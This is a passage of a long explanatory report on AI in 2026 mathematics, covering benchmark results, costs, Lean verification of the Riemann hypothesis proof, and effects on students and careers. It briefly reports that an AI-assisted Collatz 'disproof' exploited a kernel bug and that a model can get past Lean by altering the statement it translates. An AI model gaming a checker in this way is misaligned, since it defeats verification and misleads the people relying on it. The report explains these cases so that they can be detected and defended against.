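In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) explain how their system of the same name works. It used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its main model and cost 27 times as much as the model alone. The team includes Johannes Schmitt, who told Quanta Magazine about the pain of talking to chatbots, and Liam Price, one of the hobbyists who worked through the Erdős problems.

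In ProofCouncil, one copy of the model acts as the writer of a proof and another criticizes it, as in Huang and Yang's pipeline for Olympiad problems. The writer can also question a "council" of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or ask a coding agent to run a calculation. The critic remembers earlier rounds, so it can check whether the writer has addressed its objections, but its memory is cleared every three rounds. ProofCouncil submits a proof as finished only if a critic with no memory of the discussion also accepts it.

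This last check helped on Problem 10, where the critic that had followed the discussion accepted seven versions of the proof but a fresh critic rejected all seven. The human referees agreed that the proof was incomplete. The critics also made mistakes. One accepted a wrong solution to Problem 8, and none accepted the answer to Problem 3 that the referees later passed.

ProofCouncil cost only $215 to run on the four problems that it and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both solved. The remaining $2,971, or 93% of the total, went on five problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed to solve. ProofCouncil solved two of these, so each additional solution cost almost $1,500 when the three failures are included. Guth's problem was the most expensive, at $951, and ProofCouncil's answer to it was rejected. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, another organizer, worries that mathematicians' grant proposals will one day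 need large budgets for such queries.

Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. The UCLA harness, which also used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, cost 41 times as much as the model alone and passed the same five problems.

ProofCouncil's developers also tried it on 30 open problems that researchers had sent them, at about $213 per attempt. The researchers had reviewed 21 of the solutions. They judged five complete and two promising, and found useful partial progress in another eight. Four made no real progress, and two solved an easier question than the one intended. No reviewer reported a false proof. This result may be more useful to a working mathematician than the one from First Proof, whose pass mark doesn't count partial progress.

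### Penalties for wrong answers in October

In October, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 referees again graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them, this time with separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. First Proof (2026) also introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one.

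The scale ran from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Kalai and colleagues had recommended penalties of this kind to reduce confident guessing.

ProofCouncil, now running mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got nine problems right for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone got seven right for $36, so each of the two extra solutions cost about $926. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system.

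The other three entrants did much worse. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists them as Anthropic's harness Siege, which used Claude Opus 5.5; an academic harness called MerLean; and Humanize, which used Kimi K3. Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. MerLean got four right using GPT-6 Astra, which got seven right without MerLean. A poorly designed harness may make a good model perform worse, but with only ten problems, some of this difference could be luck.

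Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Humanize spent about $2,000, and every solution it submitted had major errors. The reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put it at least ten months behind. First Proof concludes that the gap between open and closed models is much wider in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI measured on general tests. One model in one harness is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The next batch, in January 2027, will test open-weight systems separately to find out how they fail.

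Citations had improved by October but were still unreliable. In June, the referees had flagged missing or wrong references in six of ProofCouncil's nine solutions. In October, they found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's ten. The writing was still generally weak, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

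### Why the three batches don't form a trend line

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Systems | open to all, including unreleased models | 4, using public models | 5, using public models |
| Who ran them | participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Time allowed | about a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Human help | not checked | none | none |
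| Grading | informal discussion | 30 referees | about 30 referees, with negative scores |
| Solved by at least one system | 6 to 8 (Litt's estimate) | 7 | 10 |
| Best single system | no official result | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone | no official result | 5, for $117 | 7, for $36 |

The February column isn't comparable with the others, because its total comes from unlimited attempts, some with human help, and from one person's reading of the proofs. The test had become much stricter by June, so comparing the totals directly would make it seem that AI had made no progress since February.

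The problems also got harder as the models improved. The organizers allowed longer proofs each time, and for the first two batches they tried candidate questions on the models then available before choosing which to use. The June score therefore partly reflects how much better the tested systems were than the models used for screening.

Ten problems is also a very small sample. A system with a steady 60% chance of solving each problem would get five or fewer right 37% of the time and seven or more right 38% of the time, so the rise from five to seven for OpenAI's model could easily be chance. First Proof also counts a two-problem gain for ProofCouncil, crediting it with the June problem it lost to technical errors.

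Still, the organizers ran both later batches under similar rules, and in October the best systems solved more problems, with longer proofs, for less money. Together, these results suggest that the systems probably did improve, though they can't show how fast.

Developers' reports of their own results need more caution. Jiang and colleagues, many of them from the team behind UCLA's June entry, later built a harness called Ansatz and reported that it passed all ten June problems. But AI models checked the answers, and the total includes continued searches and one partial answer. Jiang and colleagues note that such results differ from validation by experts.

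### Had AI finished graduate school?

In April, Quanta Magazine likened the Olympiad to AI entering an ambitious college math program and called First Proof's February results "arguably the moment they finished graduate school". The second comparison was generous, because most of the February questions were lemmas from larger works, and many would not have been publishable on their own. A doctoral student also has to work out which lemmas are worth proving and turn them into a thesis.

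The June problems allow a more direct test, because their authors recorded beforehand how hard they thought each one was:

| Problem | Authors' account of its difficulty | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (topology) | took its authors a few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 2 (Möbius bands) | quick for a good graduate student who knows Schwartz's proof | 3 of 4 |
| 8 (matroids) | within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
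| 10 (von Neumann algebras) | two or three weeks for a strong third- or fourth-year student | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (the shaken string) | took three experts four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattices) | took two experts four to five months | 2 of 3 |

The June results don't match any single stage of a human education. Every system failed the two problems that their authors had rated at the level of an advanced graduate student, yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved Problem 6 for $11. Comparing that with the experts' months of work is not quite fair, because the experts were working on a larger conjecture and had to discover that the statement was true and useful, while the model was given the statement to prove.

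By October the best system was much better than a new PhD at proving a stated result in a field chosen by someone else. A graduate student learns one area in depth and could not have answered nine of these ten questions in a day. But any supervisor would have sent back the June solutions on Möbius bands because of their poor attribution.

Research also includes questions that may have no short answer. In October GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten First Proof problems, all of which have proofs of at most 12 pages, at an average cost of $3.60 per problem attempted. A pre-release version solved two of the 68 Erdős conjectures that Thomas Bloom had selected, and nobody knows whether the remaining ones have proofs that short. Its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, who recalculated their nominal $300 limit at the model's actual prices.

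## Unreliable papers and the turn to computer-checked proof

About 30 experts caught invented citations and missing steps in First Proof because they had set aside time to read every solution. Journals can't count on that much attention for each submission. Joel David Hamkins told Quanta Magazine that he was "despairing of this ocean of slop" and that it was overwhelming the journals. Slop is AI-generated mathematics that looks plausible but is wrong, unreadable or unchecked. Daniel Litt complained of "pollution of the commons", and Thomas Bloom has described papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read.

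The amount of slop is hard to estimate. De Bie's count of 152 new papers recorded what the authors disclosed about AI, not whether their proofs were right. Good results can also add to the burden. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call some of the mathematics in OpenAI's October release astonishing and important, but they find most of the written proofs "impenetrable".

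### Cheap to write, expensive to check

In the June round of First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its solutions for about $12 per problem. The 30 referees spent two days on 39 solutions from all the systems, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. Even at a modest salary, checking a solution cost many times more than generating one with ChatGPT.

Wrong proofs take referees especially long to check because the error can be anywhere. If one of a proof's hundred steps is false, a referee who checks ten at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. A referee can often guess where a human author went wrong, since people tend to write less confidently about what they haven't understood, but an LLM's prose is equally fluent throughout.

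Authors used to do most of the work. A 150-page proof took a person months or years to write, so nobody could submit many of them. Someone with a chatbot can now produce one overnight and leave the checking to a stranger. Ernest Ryu did his own checking, but he was an expert in the field and wanted to know the answer.

arXiv's one-year suspensions for unchecked AI output shift some of the cost back to authors. They require clear evidence, however, and a false inequality on page 90 doesn't show that the author failed to read the paper, because people make such mistakes too.

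Many mathematicians hope that computers can take over the checking. Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI without validation is too unreliable for "any serious application".

### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and it is now the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. The earlier example, that the sum of two even numbers is even, takes two lines:

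```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) : ∃ c, 2*a + 2*b = 2*c :=
  ⟨a + b, by ring⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It means that for any whole numbers a and b, there is a whole number c with 2a + 2b = 2c. (ℤ stands for the whole numbers, including negative ones, and ∃ means "there is".) The second line is the proof, which gives a + b as c and calls `ring`, a procedure for routine algebra, to show that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b).

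`ring` turns the algebra into a chain of elementary steps. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from Lean's rules of logic, a few axioms, and theorems it has already accepted. So neither a mistake in `ring` nor persuasive writing can get a false theorem accepted. The textbook-sounding argument that π + e is irrational would fail because it relies on the rule that two irrational numbers always have an irrational sum, which is false and so can't be proved.

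Mathematicians working in Lean usually build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems begun in 2017, rather than starting from the axioms. Even so, a proof that takes a page in a journal may take hundreds of lines in Lean, because it must include all the details that human readers fill in for themselves. Konstantin Kakaes wrote in April that formalizing proofs was slow, took a lot of mathematical knowledge and was "a bit of a craft".

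In autoformalization, an LLM does the translating. A small example shows the usual loop, starting from the sentence "The sum of two odd numbers is even":

1. Translate the statement. The model writes `∃ c, (2*a + 1) + (2*b + 1) = 2*c`. Lean can confirm that this is a meaningful statement, but a person or another model has to compare it with the sentence.
2. Propose a proof. The model copies the proof for even numbers, `⟨a + b, by ring⟩`.
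3. Read the errors. Lean rejects the proof and displays an equation that `ring` could not prove. Its left side is 2 more than its right.
4. Repair the proof. The model changes a + b to a + b + 1, and Lean accepts it.

A research proof can take thousands of such rounds. The model usually divides the proof into small lemmas, leaves some unproved and returns to them later, as Google DeepMind's system did with the Erdős problems.

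Lean tests every change to the proof in this loop, but it can't detect when the formal statement no longer means what was intended. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that a model can get past Lean by altering the mathematics it is translating. One safeguard is to have a person approve the formal statement first and then let the model change only the proof.

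Checking proofs by computer has become much easier to learn since April. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), published in November, explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify a paper. Buzzard, who introduced the post, would not have believed in 2024 that this could happen by 2026.

### What a passing check leaves open

A week before Taylor's post, Buzzard's Xena blog published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to assessing claims that a proof has passed Lean. It recommends asking whether the formal statement matches the written one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean.

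Statements are easy to get wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard's guide gives a version equivalent to this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ x y z : ℕ, x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false. The symbol ℕ includes zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a very short proof, because no number meets both conditions.

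Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The start-up Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups of symmetries. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. It is good evidence that no group is missing, because a missing group would make the theorem false. But if a faulty definition added extra groups to the list, the theorem would be weaker and could still be proved.

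Of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, about 38 have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, with no restrictions. The main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard finds the corollary impressive in its own right. Still, a reader who noticed only that the paper came with Lean code would wrongly believe that the code proved the full conjecture.

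A different mismatch arose with OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, while Avigad and colleagues see little doubt that the result is correct. Both can be right, because a correctly translated theorem is true if Lean accepts any proof of it, even one that differs from the paper's. The written proof may still contain errors, so people who want to learn the argument from it can't rely on the Lean check.

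Bastounis and his coauthors also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They show that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical language is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem that no program can solve in every case. This limit applies to translating arbitrary texts, and an expert can still check two lines about a particular theorem.

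Extra assumptions are easier to find. Authors using Lean can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or declare new axioms, but a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`. Most of Mathlib needs only three standard axioms, among them the axiom of choice. The command doesn't flag assumptions written into the theorem as conditions, however, so somebody still has to read the statement.

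The kernel can also contain bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture holds that if we keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, we always reach 1. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug already fixed in the newest version. Lean's developers had a fix for their own kernel ready one hour after the bug report.

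The case shows that AI can find loopholes in a proof checker as well as in a scoring program. In October, Lean added four more kernels and a command that runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different weaknesses. One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Only Lean's official kernel has checked the proof, so the argument is slightly circular, and the software that runs con-leche could still have bugs.

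### The Riemann hypothesis in plain words

These precautions faced a major test about a month after they were introduced. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis the most important open problem in their subject.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, and adding up these proportions gives an estimate of how many primes there are below x. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is 130. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 here.

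Bernhard Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s can be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum makes sense only if the real part is greater than 1, but the function extends naturally to every other number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that these other zeros all have real part 1/2. A zero with real part 0.8 would make the error in the prime count grow roughly like x^0.8 instead of √x. For x = 1,000,000, x^0.8 is about 63,000 and √x is 1,000.

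Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the statement in Mathlib, which is equivalent to this slightly rearranged version:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
  (∀ k : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

It is the claim that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement is this short because Mathlib already contained the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory and the formal statement more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have worded the statement to suit the proof.

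Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the generalized hypothesis makes similar predictions for primes sorted by remainder. For example, every prime except 2 and 5 leaves a remainder of 1, 3, 7 or 9 when divided by 10, and the theorem limits how unevenly the primes can divide among these four groups.

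### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and are almost always wrong. The one Maier discusses came from Alpöge, a serious number theorist, who posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no accompanying paper.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Kakaes's account, in which Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work rather than getting the proof from a single prompt. Alpöge set the overall direction, and Claude suggested a crucial step and did much of the technical work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's admission that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

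*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one very hard estimate and two fairly well-understood deductions:

1. The estimate is an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes. It holds throughout stretches of numbers that run from some Y to Y^(3/2), for example from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are such stretches as far out as we like. Within them, the sums grow hardly faster than √x.
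2. If zeta had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, some of these sums would have to break the bound. So there is no such zero.
3. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which step 2 rules out. The remaining zeros must all have real part exactly 1/2.

Almost all the difficulty is in the estimate. Its proof uses chains of about √x theta lifts, each of which turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. For x = 1,000,000, that is about 1,000 lifts in a row. Lean has also checked steps 2 and 3 separately, with the estimate as an explicit assumption.

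### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Nobody could have read the code in a reasonable time, and nobody needed to in order to find out whether it was right. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The statement answers all four questions from Buzzard's guide:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
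| Is the formal statement right? | It is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file of raw proof steps |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | The official kernel and several independent ones accepted it |

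The kernels checked the exported proof steps rather than Alpöge's source files, so any malicious code hidden in those files could not have interfered with the result.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published logs of the checks. The exported proof takes up almost 62 gigabytes. The kernel nanoda took 28 minutes to check it on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. A few checks failed at first for technical reasons. The version of con-leche that came with Lean could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, but a newer version could. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its default step limit on five files but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

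Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel and nanoda found no errors. Naru News reports that by 26 November the Lean groups had certified only the Riemann hypothesis, but the checks by Sutherland and Rubinstein also cover the generalized theorem.

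AI also helped with the checking. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude had written con-leche. Relying on con-leche alone would be worrying, but the case also relies on Lean's official kernel, which predates this work, and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently. Anyone can download the files and repeat the tests.

The timing also attracted suspicion because Alpöge made the announcement the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. His motive could not have affected the kernels. He denied that it was commercial and called the timing terrible, according to *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

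### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers immediately began trying to shorten the proof. Removing code that the final theorem didn't use cut only about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, explains that little could be deleted because the final argument, which takes up 6.6% of the original code, depends on the rest. Much of that remaining code develops established theories that Mathlib lacked.

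On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a complete rewrite. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented computer, while the compact edition takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine. Rubinstein checked it the next day. It proves the same five theorems from the same three axioms, and all six kernels in the test accepted it.

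Readers sometimes use such line counts to measure how much mathematics the proof contains. Jay estimated that 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics by comparing the original code with a 250,000-page written version. But *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that page count a joke. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, which lowers Jay's estimate to about 310. That is surely too low for a full account, because Rubinstein's guide to the proof already has 265 pages and is far from complete.

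### A theorem that nobody can yet explain

Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, shows how far people had gotten by 22 November. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the main estimate and two smaller ones, then reduces the main estimate to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for these. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying that week that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

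Some mathematicians have started to explain the proof to others. Hundreds of people crowded into a lecture theater at the University of Cambridge on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports. Explaining it will probably take a long time. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires formal publication, general acceptance and at least two years of scrutiny.

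De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, Alpöge and Claude haven't finished. The definition reasonably describes what mathematicians want from a proof, but "empty" goes too far. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalization. Those that need only what Alpöge proved now hold without the assumption, whether or not anyone understands why.

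At about the same time, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a rival proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read it, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems. Without a formal version for Lean to check, experts may need months to decide whether such problems are fatal. Lean had checked Alpöge's proof, so mathematicians knew it was correct before they could follow it.

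### Plans to formalize the rest of mathematics

Tao told Quanta Magazine that "for the first time" it felt possible to formalize a significant fraction of mathematics with AI. Events since April have supported him. In early September an Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the theorem was the last item on a list of 100 that people working on formal proof had used as a benchmark for 20 years. The model wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days.

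Other projects have translated whole areas of mathematics into Lean. Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, notes the formalization of the Stacks Project, a vast online reference work on algebraic geometry. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists famous results that now have formal proofs in Lean or similar systems. The list includes Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres.

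The amount of code is a poor measure of this progress. The original Riemann proof is about seven times the size of Mathlib, the library mathematicians build on, and that proof and the one of Fermat's Last Theorem together are roughly twelve times its size. Buzzard could not compile the Fermat proof on his own computer, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He congratulated the company and continued his own formalization of a more modern proof.

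Seven specialists in formal proof, including Avigad and Buzzard, would like almost all of mathematics to be formalized, but they worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so another check that it is true adds little. They want formal libraries that people can use to find generalizations, connect different fields and improve definitions. In February the start-up Math, Inc. formalized Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already trying to formalize. The team tried to clean up the AI-written code but found it easier to discard it and start again, still with plenty of help from AI.

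They even call a lousy formalization worse than none, because it could use up money and take away the incentive to do the job well. They may be right about incentives, since few people win recognition for formalizing a theorem a second time. Their argument is less convincing about the code. Sernau's team needed only days to rewrite the Riemann proof at a two-hundredth of its length, so bad code may be much easier to replace than it was in February. However, a short proof of one theorem isn't necessarily a good library. The compact edition was written to save lines, and its parts may be hard to reuse.

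Tau Ceti, a library built on top of Mathlib, is one attempt to make something reusable, and it already contains the definitions for Axiom's classification theorem. According to the Lean website, people direct the work through carefully planned roadmaps, AI systems write and review the code, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. This removes most of the human labor from formalization, but the kernel can't check whether a definition matches the intended concept. For the sporadic groups, at least, it seems that no person has done that check yet.

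## Students, careers and what mathematicians want to keep

According to Quanta Magazine, even the keenest users of AI in mathematics worry about its effect on the training students get from years of homework. Somebody will eventually have to check the definitions of the sporadic groups, and that person will probably have learned how through such training.

### From homework to research

Their worry has four steps:

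1. Students learn mathematics by struggling with problems.
2. Chatbots solve the problems for them, so many students skip the struggle.
3. Fewer students learn to tell a sound proof from one that only looks sound.
4. Research runs short of people who can direct AI and judge its work.

Suppose a homework problem is to prove or disprove that the sum of two irrational numbers is always irrational. One student spends an hour trying to prove it before finding a counterexample, while another gets the same counterexample from a chatbot in seconds. The first student is more likely to object when a model's proof relies on the false rule.

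Ravi Vakil made a similar point in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians, in a panel discussion that Quanta Magazine released as *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). He said that a model's first answer to a question is a milestone, but a student's first answer is exciting because the student has learned how to think.

Terence Tao fears that AI will discourage students from building up their "mental muscles", because it can instantly solve many of the problems that mathematicians assign. Joel David Hamkins used to set a lot of homework, but AI now writes a substantial fraction of what students turn in. He doesn't want to be "the AI cop", so he now relies on quizzes and work in class. Ken Ono, who is optimistic about AI in research, worries about jobs as well as training "at all levels". A mathematician whom Kakaes doesn't name fears that AI, while speeding up today's researchers, will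 prevent universities from producing new ones.

AI can do students' homework, and Hamkins's experience makes it likely that many students let it, though he teaches at one university and gives no figures. Whether they learn less as a result is less clear, because students can also use a chatbot to find mistakes in their own reasoning, as Ernest Ryu did with his lecture notes. Kakaes cites no measurements of the effect on learning. In *Rethinking Maths education*, Serraille (2026) defends the value of examples and experiments for students, but likewise argues from personal experience, as a doctoral student at ETH Zurich and a volunteer for mathematics Olympiads.

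A good experiment would randomly choose which sections of a course may use AI for homework, then give all students the same exam without AI. The exam should include faulty proofs for students to diagnose, since that is the skill in question. Hamkins's remedy, having students work in class, should also be tested. It shows what students can do alone, but an hour is too short for a problem that takes a week of thought, which is the kind of homework closest to research.

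The effect on research will take much longer to measure, because most students who started university in autumn 2025 and go on to a doctorate won't finish it until the 2030s.

But research still benefits from people with this training. Tamara Kolda, an applied mathematician, contributed a question to the February round of First Proof. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, she explains that two AI systems solved it with a published technique that her own solution didn't use, and neither cited a source. She suspected there was a source only because the two answers were so similar, and she had to find it herself. A student without her experience might have mistaken the technique for a new idea.

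Lean can do much of the checking, but it wouldn't have found Kolda's missing source. She also argues that people would still be essential if models stopped inventing facts and citations, because mathematicians would have to decide which questions to ask and which theorems to prove. This takes experience, so she considers helping a beginner choose a problem the main job of a doctoral advisor. AI makes that job harder, since a short lemma that would once have been a good first problem may now cost a few dollars to prove.

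### Careers in universities and companies

In October the blog Proofs and Prompts published an anonymous doctoral student's doubts about who would become the mathematicians of "Math 2.0". Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut replied on the blog in *A Response to "Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?"* (2026), urging professors in particular to read the post because many students have the same doubts.

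Part of the problem is that AI can produce papers faster than any student. At the July panel, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that if someone gives a model 1,000 problems and it solves 1% of them, that makes ten good papers a year, which would be a fantastic career for a mathematician. Universities that count papers when they hire will need a different measure.

Vakil is more worried that people will use AI as an excuse to cut graduate programs and science funding. He called this a "Trojan horse for anti-intellectualism" and said that such cuts were already happening. He thinks technology has always accelerated science and that the evidence so far is that AI is doing the same, though he made no guarantees. If he is right about the cuts, young mathematicians could lose their jobs because people believe AI can do their work before it actually can.

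Some established mathematicians have moved to companies, including Ryu and Ono, who became Axiom's "founding mathematician". Kakaes doesn't report why either moved. In May 2025, before joining Axiom, Ono was one of 30 academics who spent a weekend writing questions that they could answer but a model could not. Scientific American reported that he gave OpenAI's o4-mini what he considered an open question at the level of a good PhD problem, and watched "in stunned silence" as the model solved it within ten minutes.

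Jeremy Avigad says the companies want mathematicians because they increasingly believe that general intelligence will require the precision of mathematics as well as the insights of machine learning.

One attraction of such a job for a mathematician is access to unreleased systems like FullProof. But as more experts join the companies, fewer of the people who know the strongest models can judge them independently. Ono's public concern about training shows that an employee can still speak critically. However, Jim Portegies of the Eindhoven University of Technology told Scientific American that companies often keep important technical details private, and that more than a year passed between DeepMind's announcement of AlphaProof's Olympiad results and the peer-reviewed account of its methods.

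The Leiden Declaration, in a passage quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026), warns that companies' involvement may favor questions that suit AI over questions that matter more for understanding. This would put people who lack access to AI, or choose not to use it, at a disadvantage.

Tao has a related fear that mathematicians may stop telling each other about promising ideas. In a passage on Willison's blog, he warns that good open problems are running out like a mineral deposit, and that even a rumor about someone's work can now set off a massive AI effort to solve the problem first. Students would suffer more than most from this secrecy, since they depend on others to tell them what is worth trying.

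### Venkatesh on what a proof leaves out

Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study is the most cautious person quoted in the feature. Like Tao, he has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He told Kakaes that AI could deprive mathematicians of their direct experience of understanding, and that there are "valuable things in our culture which we should try to keep". He makes this argument more fully in his essay *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* (2025).

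Venkatesh starts with the attempt, around 1900, to make mathematics mechanical. Its supporters wanted every theorem to follow from stated rules, so that faulty intuition could do no harm. But as the American mathematician Edward Huntington pointed out, the rules don't determine which definitions to make or which questions to ask. In logic, for example, we can define "a or b" as "not (not a and not b)". A person chose to name this combination of "and" and "not", since the rules permit countless others and give no reason to prefer this one.

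A definition can be logically perfect and still be useless to people. A group, in the mathematical sense, is a collection of things that we can combine and undo, such as the shuffles of a deck of cards. Textbooks usually define it with a few simple rules, one of which is that every element has an inverse that undoes it. A theorem-proving program called OTTER showed that a single equation is enough:

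x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u.

Every group obeys this equation, as is easy to check. The product z · z⁻¹ has no effect, y cancels, then x cancels, and only u is left. Surprisingly, the converse also holds, so anything that obeys the equation must be a group. OTTER's proof of this takes about 30 lines, and it is very hard to see how one line leads to the next. Venkatesh writes that he could never use this definition in his course.

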